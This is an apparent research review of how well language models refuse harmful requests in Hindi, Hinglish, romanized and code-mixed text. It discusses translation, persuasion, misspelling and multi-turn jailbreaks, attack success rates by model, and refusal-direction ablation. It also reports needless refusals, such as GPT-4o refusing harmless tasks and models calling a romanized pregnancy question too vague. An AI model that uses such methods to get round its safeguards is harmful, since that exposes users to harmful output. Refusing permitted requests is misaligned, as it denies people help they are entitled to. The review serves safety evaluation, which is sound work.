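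The single-language figure averages all five languages, and English was usually the safest of them, so a comparison with English alone would show a larger rise. For Hindi speakers, though, the average is arguably the more useful baseline, because most of them would not otherwise have asked in English. The result for pairs without English could also matter in India, where people mix Hindi with Marathi, Punjabi or Bengali, but nobody has shown that it applies to those languages.

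In the most recent text test, from October, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*) put parts of 190 harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from March, refused between 97.4 and 99.5 percent of the requests in every arrangement, including the all-English one. Mistral Small 4 refused 88.4 percent in English and as few as 73.7 percent in one mixture. Its refusal rate also depended on which part of the request was in Spanish. The prompts were English sentences with machine-translated phrases inserted, so they are less natural than Hinglish, and again none included Hindi.

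These results suggest that mixing weakens refusal in some models, mostly smaller open ones, but hardly at all in others. No other comparable test with two languages shows an effect as large as the one in Banerjee and colleagues' generic set. Part of the difference must come from their models, which are small and now old, and part from their prompts. A developer can't use an average across models to determine how a particular product handles Hinglish.

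### Hindi in Latin letters

The best evidence that script matters by itself comes from a study of medical triage, not refusal. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o produce native-script and romanized versions of 453 health questions, most of them originally in English, in Hindi, four other Indian languages and Nepali. Models had to say whether each question was an emergency. Their scores, which measure accuracy while accounting for the size of each category, averaged 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score was about 3 points lower. The gap was smaller in Hindi and Punjabi than in Kannada and Telugu.

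The content was the same in both scripts, so differences between the people who use each script can't explain the gap. On the nonprofit's real messages, converting romanized text to native script nearly eliminated the gap. Qwen3-80B scored 70.5 on the romanized messages, 78.0 after conversion, and 78.2 on messages originally typed in a native script.

Studies disagree on whether models refuse less when a language is typed in Latin letters. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested translation, mixing and romanization separately, on 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15 percent of the prompts in Devanagari Hindi and 99 percent in romanized Hindi. In the jailbreak tests in *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), romanization instead lowered attack success from 75.5 to 41.6 percent on average across 12 South Asian languages.

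There are good reasons to doubt the 99 percent figure. Ifebi and colleagues counted a response as a successful attack if it wasn't a refusal, was long enough and was in an expected language. If Llama misread the romanized text and wrote something harmless about another subject, that would count too. They also used a program to romanize the text, and its output may not resemble what people type.

The results for Yoruba, a Nigerian language that already uses Latin letters, are even harder to accept. Romanizing it should change little beyond accent marks, yet Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 75 percent of the translated Yoruba prompts and refused all of the "romanized" ones. The alphabet can't have caused a change that large. The same process produced the Hindi figure, so the Hindi test needs repeating with human-typed text and a judge that checks for actual harm before it can support Ifebi and colleagues'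 conclusion that script determines how vulnerable a model is to this kind of prompt.

### Deliberate misspelling

An attacker can misspell words on purpose to keep a model from recognizing them. The ordinary spelling variation in romanized Hindi can look similar, but it is a different problem, and the available figures cover only deliberate misspelling.

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, compared 460 harmful prompts in English, in Hinglish, and in Hinglish with deliberate misspellings. They had reworded all the prompts, including the English ones, to be less direct. Each model answered every prompt six times, at different levels of randomness, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, without an added jailbreak template.

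| Model | English | Hinglish | Misspelled Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 24 | 50 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 6 | 34 | 63 |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 24 | 65 | 55 |
| Mistral (7B) | 68 | 74 | 68 |

Moving from English to Hinglish raised the rate in all four models, the same direction Banerjee and colleagues found. Misspelling the Hinglish then raised it much further in GPT-4o-mini and Llama but lowered it somewhat in Gemma and Mistral. The models seem to have split partly because some understood the misspelled requests better than others. Among GPT-4o-mini's responses that weren't refusals, 99 percent still addressed the original request. For Gemma, that share fell from 89 percent in ordinary Hinglish to 65 percent with misspellings, so the misspellings were confusing the model as well as getting past its safety training.

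About half of Llama's rise from 6 percent in English to 63 percent in the last column came from deliberate misspelling. A study that compared only those two conditions might have attributed the whole rise to Hinglish. The other half can't be divided among the effects of changing the language, mixing languages and using Latin letters, because Aswal and Jaiswal didn't include plain Hindi in either script. Their test also doesn't show the effect of ordinary spelling variation, such as typing *muje* for *mujhe*, where the user isn't hiding anything and the word is harmless in either spelling.

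### Ordinary Hinglish and current models

No published study appears to measure how often the newest models refuse plain harmful requests in everyday Hinglish. The models in the Hindi studies above are small and at least a generation old. Garg and colleagues' October test was otherwise well suited to the question, but it did not include Hinglish. Anthropic did not give a separate rate for Hinglish in the April breakdown.

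Most of the evidence on stronger models concerns ability rather than refusal. Das and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, among other models, on romanized mixed instructions, but measured how accurately they did their tasks. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.9 points lower on questions that switched languages than on English ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7.6 points lower. Losses of this size make a sharp drop in refusals seem unlikely for the best models, though a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it. GPT-5.4-mini's steady refusals in mixed Chinese and Spanish are more direct evidence, and encouraging. The gaps between English and other languages in older, smaller models remain the best reason to test Hinglish.

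Harmless requests have been studied even less. Needless refusals were the clearest weakness in standard Hindi, yet neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Aswal and Jaiswal measured them in Hinglish. Results from the maternal health messages suggest one way the problem could appear. Four of the strongest models wrongly answered that non-emergency messages lacked enough information in 12.8 percent of cases in native scripts and 25.2 percent in Latin letters. For example, GPT-4o called a romanized Hindi question about what a woman should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy too vague, although it had no trouble with similar questions in English and in Marathi's native script.

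## How much weaker is refusal under deliberate attack?

An attacker can reword a harmful request, wrap it in extra instructions, spread it over several messages or translate it into a language the model handles badly. These attacks also work in English, often very well, so a high success rate in Hindi is little evidence of weaker refusal in Hindi without the English rate for comparison, which some studies don't report.

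### Translation as the attack

In 2023, translation alone was enough to get past the refusals of one of the strongest models. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Human annotators sorted the answers. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

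| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |

This study's best-known figure, 79 percent, is the share of instructions that worked in at least one of four low-resource languages. No single language came close to that rate. Yong and colleagues classed Hindi as high-resource, and it had the highest success rate in that group. In Hindi, 34 instructions worked, compared with 5 in English. That difference is too large to be chance, but Hindi's success rate was much closer to English's than to Zulu's.

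Two other studies from the same month also found more unsafe responses in languages of northern India and Bangladesh than in English. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 18.3 percent of prompts in Hindi, 37.4 percent in Bengali and 1.0 percent in English. The prompts were a mix of plain requests and several kinds of attack. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) left Hindi out of its main test but included Bengali, where plain harmful requests drew unsafe responses 28.3 percent of the time from ChatGPT and 12.7 percent from GPT-4. Both models stayed below 1 percent in English.

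Deng and colleagues also repeated the test with an English jailbreak text that was circulating online. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose from 0.95 to 28.25 percent in English and from 5.96 to 40.71 percent on average in nine other languages. The average rate in the other languages was about six times the English rate without the attack and 1.4 times with it, but the gap grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. People who say that language matters less under attack are usually thinking of the ratio, but a developer counting harmful responses should care more about the gap in percentage points.

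When the team translated the jailbreak text as well, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate in the nine languages fell from 80.9 to 58.7 percent. The drop was largest in low-resource languages, probably because the model no longer understood the jailbreak instructions.

### Later models

Translation alone now seems much less effective. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English and four African languages. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 had a jailbreak rate above 10 percent in any language, reaching 17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Swahili. These rates are rough because the test used 47 prompts.

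However, the improvement since 2023 is smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their results with a rate of 83.49 percent that they attribute to Deng and colleagues' test of ChatGPT in Swahili. That figure must come from the test with the added jailbreak text. On plain translated requests, Deng and colleagues' three low-resource languages averaged 14.92 percent, and Bengali's rate was 28.25 percent, so Swahili's could not have been higher than 16.5 percent.

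Attacks spread over several messages still succeeded often, in 53 to 84 percent of English conversations and 42 to 71 percent of Swahili ones, depending on the model. The conversations came from a collection of English jailbreaks that had already succeeded against some model, which tilts the comparison toward higher success in English. When native speakers ran the attacks instead of machine translations being used, success in isiZulu rose from 49 to 62 percent. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to better translation, but the English rate also rose, from 73 to 88 percent, with no translation involved. Some of the gain must have come from people adapting to the model's replies.

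For Hindi, the most relevant test of newer models is *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next as agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The study compared how often attacks succeeded as a conversation went on in English and six other languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu than in English. The study found that Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, but did not find this for Hindi, even though everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very close. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so it is not quite the current frontier, but it is much newer than the GPT-4 of 2023.

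### Persuasion in Hindi and in English

Smaller open models do far worse. For *IndicSafeEval*, published in September 2026, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reword 300 harmful questions, 30 from each of ten categories, using each of six kinds of persuasion. They then used Google Translate to put the resulting 1,800 English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. A native speaker rated 50 of the Hindi translations at 4.9 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.4 for fluency.

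Five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) answered the prompts. An LLM judge scored each response from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The average success rate was highest in Hindi (72.3 percent), followed by Marathi (66.5), Bengali (66.4), English (66.2) and Punjabi (58.6). The judge was probably a little strict, because the team told it in advance that the model should not comply. It counted 54 successful attacks among 100 Hindi responses, while human annotators counted 49.

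Mondal and colleagues also put the original, unpersuasive questions to three of the models. The table shows attack success rates, in percent.

| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Hindi | Persuasion, English | Persuasion, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 39.0 | 33.0 | 85.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 40.0 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 51.7 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Sarvam-M (24B) | – | – | 50.3 | 68.7 |
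| Llama-3-Nanda-10B | – | – | 50.3 | 68.3 |

Persuasion raised the English rate by 40 to 46 points in the three models with both figures. In Hindi, it raised the rate by 42 points for Gemma, 38 for Qwen and 20 for Llama. Persuasion made a much bigger difference than language, and it didn't work better in Hindi.

Llama's results on plain questions are an exception to the earlier finding that models refuse about as well in Hindi as in English. It failed to refuse almost twice as often in Hindi, a gap far too large to be chance with 300 questions. Under persuasion the gap almost disappeared, because Llama's refusals weakened in English too.

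The rates without persuasion look alarming partly because they include questions that many people would consider harmless. For example, the models answered plain questions about political lobbying at least 93 percent of the time in both languages. The questions about illegal activity are more informative. Without persuasion, the three models answered 10 to 23 percent of these in Hindi and 7 to 10 percent in English. With persuasion, they answered 80 to 86 percent in Hindi and 78 to 89 percent in English. Some of this rise may come from rewording that turned a request for help into a milder question about how a crime works.

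The overall average is six points higher in Hindi than in English, almost entirely because of two models, Sarvam-M and Nanda (a version of Llama built for Hindi). Without them, the average is slightly lower in Hindi (75.0 percent) than in English (76.9 percent).

Sarvam-M and Nanda, the two models adapted for India, may be especially easy to persuade in Hindi, but this needs confirming because their English success rates don't match the stated number of prompts. Each combination of category and persuasion type has 30 prompts, so its success rate should be a multiple of 3.33 percent. The English rates for the other three models all fit this pattern, as do the Hindi rates for all five. But one of the English rates for Sarvam-M and Nanda is 88.5 percent, which falls between 26 and 27 successes out of 30. Those two sets of English results must have come from a different number of responses or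 a different calculation.

Nanda is also the reason Hindi ranks above the other Indian languages. Attacks on it succeeded 68 percent of the time in Hindi but 26 percent in Bengali and 23 percent in Punjabi, as Mondal and colleagues point out. Across the other four models, the success rate is highest in Bengali at 76.3 percent, followed by Marathi at 73.8 percent and Hindi at 73.5 percent.

Larger models resisted better. The team tested Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini only on the physical-harm questions, where they failed 48.3 percent and 34.8 percent of the time in Hindi. The five smaller models failed on 78 to 85 percent of those questions. There are no English results for the two larger models, so their Hindi results can't show the effect of language.

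### When weak language skills look like safety

Mondal and colleagues warn against reading the lower attack success rates in Punjabi and Marathi as better safety, because a model that writes poor Punjabi may fail to refuse and still not produce anything harmful enough to count as a successful attack.

Llama-3.1-8B is a good example. The attack success rate is the share of prompts it didn't clearly refuse, multiplied by the share of those responses that scored 4 or 5:

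- Hindi: 84.7% × 84.5% = 71.6%
- Punjabi: 96.6% × 67.4% = 65.1%

Attacks on Llama succeeded less often in Punjabi than in Hindi, but Llama clearly refused only 3.4 percent of the Punjabi prompts, compared with 15.3 percent of the Hindi ones. About a quarter of its Punjabi responses were partly helpful, but not enough to count as successful attacks. If Llama's Punjabi improved without better safety training, attacks could easily succeed more often in Punjabi than in Hindi.

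The team also told a model to answer Punjabi prompts in English. The model appears to be Gemma3-4B, since the results without the instruction match its scores exactly. On 180 prompts about illegal activity, attack success rose from 68.9 to 82.2 percent with the instruction. This fits the idea that the model's weak Punjabi had been lowering the score, although the instruction could have changed its behavior in other ways.

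Weak language skills don't always lower the score, however. On plain questions, Gemma failed more often in Punjabi (61 percent) than in English (39) or Hindi (33). In Punjabi, a failure to recognize harmful requests may have outweighed any difficulty in answering them. Nanda, which had a low failure rate in Punjabi, clearly refused 55 percent of the prompts, though it is hard to know whether it recognized the harm or refused text it couldn't follow.

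### What IndicJR counts as a jailbreak

IndicJR, the largest test for the region, has a more basic problem: most of its prompts ask for nothing harmful. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri published it in February, with 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and ran them on 12 models. They report that attacks in ordinary free text succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time.

| Type of prompt | Fixed format | Free text | Total |
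|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless task with an attack around it | 37,236 | 2,400 | 39,636 |
| Harmless task, no attack | 3,600 | 120 | 3,720 |
| Harmful request, no attack | 1,800 | 60 | 1,860 |

The harmless tasks use passages from Wikipedia. In the fixed-format part, the model must label its response as a refusal, compliance or abstention, and compliance with an attacked task counts as a jailbreak. In free text, any response without a refusal phrase counts as a jailbreak. One scored example in the paper is a short Odia passage explaining that doors close off an entrance and keep a house safe. The model labeled its response as compliance and added an irrelevant remark about geography and population, and the response was scored as a jailbreak.

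A perfectly safe and helpful model should do harmless tasks, so it would score close to 100 percent in free text. All 12 models scored between 93 and 100 percent. The attacks are useful for testing whether pressure can make a model ignore its instructions. But no prompt in IndicJR combines an attack with a harmful request, so it can't measure how often attacks produce harmful output.

The fixed-format scores are misleading in the other direction. GPT-4o had the lowest jailbreak rate, 50.8 percent, but it also refused 65 percent of the harmless tasks with no attack around them. It refused none of those tasks in free text. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri recognize that the format causes much of the refusal, but a model can still improve its main score by refusing harmless tasks.

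The results on the 1,860 harmful requests are far less dramatic. In the fixed format, ten of the 12 models produced flagged content in about 2 percent of responses or fewer, while Qwen 1.5 7B did so in 12 percent and Sarvam 1 in 39 percent. In free text, eight models produced no flagged content, but the same models failed to refuse 12 to 21 percent of the harmful requests. The detector looks for a planted marker and for words on a list, so it would miss harmful help that uses different words. GPT-4o's true rate of harmful free-text responses is probably between zero and 12 percent, the share of requests it failed to refuse.

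None of this gives a useful comparison for Hindi. The free-text part has only five harmful requests per language, so one response changes the Hindi rate by 20 points. English is also not among the 12 languages.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Sarvam 1 reportedly complied with 96 percent of the attacked tasks and abstained on 85 percent, but these can't both be shares of the same responses. Llama 3.3 70B has an overall score of 0.98 in one table and 0.45 in another. The benchmark's rankings of individual models therefore deserve little weight.

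### Why the score falls in Latin letters

In IndicJR's most surprising result, the average jailbreak score fell from 0.755 in native scripts to 0.416 in romanized text, and was 0.488 when lines alternated between the two. For Hindi alone, the scores were 0.750 in Devanagari, 0.394 in romanized text and 0.505 in the alternating version. At first sight, typing Hindi in Latin letters appears to cut the jailbreak risk almost in half.

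But Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran this comparison only on the attacked harmless tasks in the fixed format, so a lower score means that models completed fewer harmless tasks. The models may have refused more often, abstained, or failed to understand the text. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also count a response in a broken format as an abstention, so confusion can lower the score without any refusal. When they reviewed needless refusals, they found that models had sometimes responded that the user had supplied no text. Models had similar trouble with romanized health questions from real users.

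The fall also varied widely between models. Gemma 2's score dropped by 0.64 on average and GPT-4o's by 0.09, while Qwen 1.5's and Sarvam 1's barely changed. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri think the tokenizer is responsible, because it splits romanized words into awkward pieces. Their data give this explanation little support. The number of tokens per character correlates at only 0.09 with the change in score, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. The correlation is also positive, so scores tended to fall slightly less on text with more tokens per character, the opposite of what we would expect if the tokenizer were responsible.

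The paper describes one harmful request in Odia that several models answered in native script but often refused in Latin letters. A single example can't establish a pattern. A program also produced all the benchmark's romanized text, without the spelling variation found in people's writing.

Ifebi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from IndicJR about Latin letters, but their scoring can count a confused reply as a successful attack. If romanized Hindi simply confuses a model, IndicJR will tend to make Latin letters look safer, while Ifebi and colleagues' test will tend to make Latin letters look more dangerous.

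## Why does safety carry over in some cases and fail in others?

A model that answers a harmful Hindi request may have failed to detect the harm, detected it without refusing, or misinterpreted the whole request. Refusal rates don't show which of these happened, so researchers have begun to study open models, where they can read and change the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Outsiders can't do this with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and most of the studies cover languages other than Hindi.

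### Measuring a refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To find a refusal direction, researchers run many harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the activations of each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. They can score any new prompt by projecting its activations onto this direction. A high score means the prompt resembles the harmful group.

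In an invented example, each prompt is represented by two numbers. If harmful English prompts average (5, 4) and harmless ones average (1, 1), the difference is (4, 3). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).

| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful prompt, English | (5, 4) | 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 |
| Average harmless prompt, English | (1, 1) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 |
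| Harmful prompt, Hindi | (4, 2) | 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 |
| Harmful prompt, less familiar language | (3, 1.5) | 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.3 |
| Harmless prompt, less familiar language | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 |

Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 3.9, halfway between the two English averages. It would refuse the harmful Hindi prompt but answer the harmful prompt in the less familiar language, which scores 3.3. That is still far above the harmless score of 0.7 in that language, so the scores separate harmful from harmless, but the English cutoff is too high to catch the harmful prompt. This is a simplification, because real models have no explicit cutoff.

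Researchers can also remove the direction from a model's activations or add more of it. If refusals disappear when they remove it or return when they add it, the direction influences refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

### Do languages share the direction?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that languages share a refusal direction. It tested 14 languages, though not Hindi. Removing the direction taken from English made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and models then usually complied with close to 90 percent of harmful requests or more. This supports developers' assumption that refusals learned in English will transfer to other languages.

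For Hindi, the closest evidence comes from *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), which studied Sarvam-30B, an open Indian model, in English, Hindi and four other Indian languages. It used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless twin. In the middle of the network, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests in English had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle) with the corresponding directions in the Indian languages. But the signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English.

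Ifebi and colleagues found much less agreement between languages. They report angles of 40 to 65 degrees from English even for high-resource languages, whereas a cosine of 0.90 is an angle of about 26 degrees. They compared the weights of trained classifiers, not differences between averages. Two classifiers can have quite different weights and still label nearly every prompt the same way, so these angles probably understate how much the languages share.

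Refusal directions do not transfer reliably from every language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. The model already answered 88 percent of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik, and removing directions taken from those languages did not reliably weaken refusal in any language. Belarusian, where the model answered 25 percent, behaved much more like English. Hindi probably behaves like Belarusian, but Ivanova didn't test it.

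### A weaker signal outside English

If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain the failures. Wang and colleagues attribute them to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese.

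However, these scores predict failures poorly. Yoruba had the highest of the four non-English scores and German the lowest, yet Llama answered 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German. The pattern is more convincing in Ivanova's test, where the score fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) covers 23 languages, including Hindi. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused before any changes to its activations.

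| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Hindi | Harmless, English | Harmless, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 66.3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9 | 92.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7 | 67.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

With 572 harmful prompts per language, drops of 23 and 26 points can't be chance. They show that the earlier finding, that models refuse plain requests in Hindi about as often as in English, doesn't hold for every model. That finding came mostly from larger or newer models. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of the first model in the table, refused slightly more often in Hindi than in English when Garg and colleagues tested it. The prompts and judges differed between the tests, so size may not be the whole explanation, but anyone deploying a small model shouldn't assume that its refusals carry over to Hindi.

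Aziz and colleagues then scored prompts with a direction taken from ten high-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones but lower than harmful prompts in English, as in the invented example. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, but it had to be added more strongly in lower-resource languages.

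The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the score could partly reflect subject or style. Ifebi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length and structure. Their classifiers still separated the two well in the group of languages that includes Hindi. Information about harm therefore seems to be present in Hindi, although a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

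A warning about testing gives similar evidence without examining the models' internals. When Garg and colleagues told models that a conversation was a safety test, refusals of harmful requests in Indian languages rose by 14.4 points and caught up with English. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 4.5 points, from 6.9 to 11.3 percent. If the models couldn't recognize the harm, the two rates should have risen about equally. The warning was more selective in English, where refusals rose by 10.6 points for harmful requests and 1.1 points for harmless ones. Greater caution would produce this difference between languages if the models have more trouble telling harmful and harmless requests apart in Indian languages.

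### Recognized but not refused

Some failures remain even when the signal is strong enough. Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to decide which prompts in six low-resource languages to boost along the harmful direction, then examined the harmful requests that the models still answered. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94 percent of these. In Qwen, it had detected the harm in 68 percent, and the model complied despite the boost. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. The cause of failure therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

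Kompella and Mahajan offer a possible reason based on Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialized subnetworks, or experts. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two were shared. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to the direction associated with harm. They conclude that the model detects harm in much the same way across languages but refuses using parts specific to each language.

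Their results also fit a simpler explanation: the model may often recognize harm in Indian languages, but too weakly to refuse. The harm signal starts out at least a third weaker in those languages. When they added the harm direction at every step of the response, 65 percent of the harmful requests that the model had answered in Indian languages became refusals, compared with 4 percent of harmless requests. Weak detection could therefore account for much of the gap.

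### When understanding outruns safety training

Pretraining covers many more kinds of language than safety training does. A model can learn Hinglish from web comments without seeing a refusal in it, so it may be able to answer a harmful Hinglish question without having learned to decline it. This mismatch should be most dangerous where a model understands a form of language well but has seen few safety examples in similar language.

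Sarvam-M and Nanda, which seemed easier to persuade in Hindi than in English, might be examples. A direct test would require knowing which languages and scripts a developer's safety data covers.

The mismatch matters less if a model represents a form left out of safety training similarly to one that was included. Models may represent Hinglish less like English than they do Devanagari Hindi. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) collected 21,139 sentences in English, Devanagari Hindi and romanized Hinglish. They gave models an English sentence and 11 candidates in another form, one of which had the same meaning. mBERT, an older multilingual model that analyzes text but doesn't write it, picked the right Hindi sentence 72.3 percent of the time and the right Hinglish one 55.7 percent. Further training on Hinglish brought English and Hinglish closer together in the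 models' representations but generally pushed English and Hindi apart. The models also gave more weight to the English words in Hinglish than to the Hindi ones.

So a refusal could transfer from English to Hindi and still fail in Hinglish. But Mazumder and colleagues didn't study chat models or test refusal. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, however, reports that an internal signal distinguishing true from invented answers does survive in Hinglish. That study used artificial Hinglish, and two of its three models gave too few answers of one kind for reliable estimates. Neither study establishes whether the harm signal survives in Hinglish.

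### What the tokenizer does to Hindi

Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge sequences that are common in their training data into larger pieces. A Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. The table uses the earlier harmless question about a loan. Its byte counts are exact (with the dots under ज़ and ड़ stored as separate characters), but the splits are made up for illustration, since every tokenizer splits text differently.

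| Form | Bytes | Possible split | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38 | What · do · I · have · to · do · to · get · this · loan · ? | 11 |
| Devanagari Hindi | 98 | इस · क · र्ज़ · के · लिए · मु · झे · क्या · करना · पड़े · गा · ? | 12 |
| Romanized Hindi | 39 | Is · kar · z · ke · li · ye · mu · j · he · k · ya · kar · na · p · ade · ga · ? | 17 |

Romanized Hindi takes hardly any more bytes than English, but its words may be too rare in the tokenizer's training data to get their own tokens. Some of its tokens also match English words. *Is* means "this" in Hindi, and the tokenizer might split *mujhe* so that the last token is "he". The model has to infer from context that these tokens are Hindi. A spelling variant such as *parega* gives the model another token sequence to interpret.

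The way a tokenizer splits text could plausibly weaken a model's recognition of harm, but the evidence is thin. In IndicJR, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report correlations of about 0.3 between the change in jailbreak score and two features of the text, its share of Latin letters and its bytes per character. Each correlation accounts for about 9 percent of the variation, and the two features are nearly the same measurement, because replacing Devanagari with Latin letters lowers the bytes per character. Neither feature depends on the tokenizer, and tokens per character, which does, had almost no correlation with the change in score.

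*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a separate benchmark of prompts about Indian social and political harms, checked a sample of 5,000 prompts for unknown tokens, the placeholders that some tokenizers use for characters they can't represent. It found none, which makes it unlikely that models simply can't read the scripts. But the check used the tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R, not those of the ten chat models tested. A tokenizer that can fall back on bytes also never needs the placeholder, however badly it breaks up a word. So the result doesn't rule out problems caused by badly split words, and it doesn't cover romanized text.

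Tokenization also can't easily explain Phi's jump in failures when English was mixed with German.

### Which words the model relies on

Banerjee and colleagues tried to explain the jumps they found in mixed text by measuring how much each word in a prompt contributed to the response. They used integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a blank input into the real prompt and adds up each word's influence on the output during the change. They ranked the words by influence and gave each a value of 1 divided by its rank. A word's "saliency drift" is its value in the English prompt minus its value in the mixed prompt. A word that falls from first place to fourth drifts by 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while one that falls from ninth to tenth drifts by only about 0.01.

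Banerjee and colleagues then sorted the prompts by outcome. When the English response was safe and the mixed-language one was harmful, hostile words such as "disgusting" and "parasites" lost influence in the mixed prompt. Their influence changed little when both responses were harmful or both were safe. In one Hindi example, the influence score fell from 0.92 to 0.33 for *nuksan* (damage) and from 0.87 to 0.41 for "immigrants", but hardly moved for the neutral word "sites". They conclude that mixing languages keeps the model from detecting the hostile words.

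The drift could instead result from the harmful response. Integrated gradients estimate how much each input word influenced the response the model gave. A refusal that objects to prejudice depends on the prejudiced words, while a response that accepts the question's premise may depend more on other words. Influence would then shift whenever a refusal turned into a harmful response, whatever the cause, and stay about the same when both responses were of the same kind. This matches the reported results.

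In a more informative experiment, they translated only selected words of the English questions and asked for a mixed-language response. For Mistral in Bengali, attack success was 20 percent with fully English questions and 64 percent with fully mixed ones. Translating only the most toxic word gave 28 percent, and translating the two most toxic words gave 18 percent. In Spanish, the rates were 19 percent for fully English questions, 76 percent for fully mixed ones, 51 percent for the most toxic word and 39 percent for the top two, so translating toxic words had some effect there. But translating less toxic words gave 64 to 65 percent on average across the ten languages, close to the 72 percent for full mixing.

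Disguising hostile words did less damage than changing the words around them, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that context matters more. This suggests that models fail more because the sentence is unfamiliar than because they overlook a few hostile words. However, some translations may have softened the question. In one Bengali example, "psychopaths" became *pagol*, a much milder word meaning "mad".

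### Confusion and mistaken refusals

A model that handles a language poorly can respond to a harmful request with harmless nonsense or refuse a harmless one. In the test by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B barely distinguished between harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba, refusing 43.5 percent of the former and 39.8 percent of the latter. It distinguished them far better in Hindi, so poor comprehension can't be the main reason it answered a third of the harmful Hindi requests.

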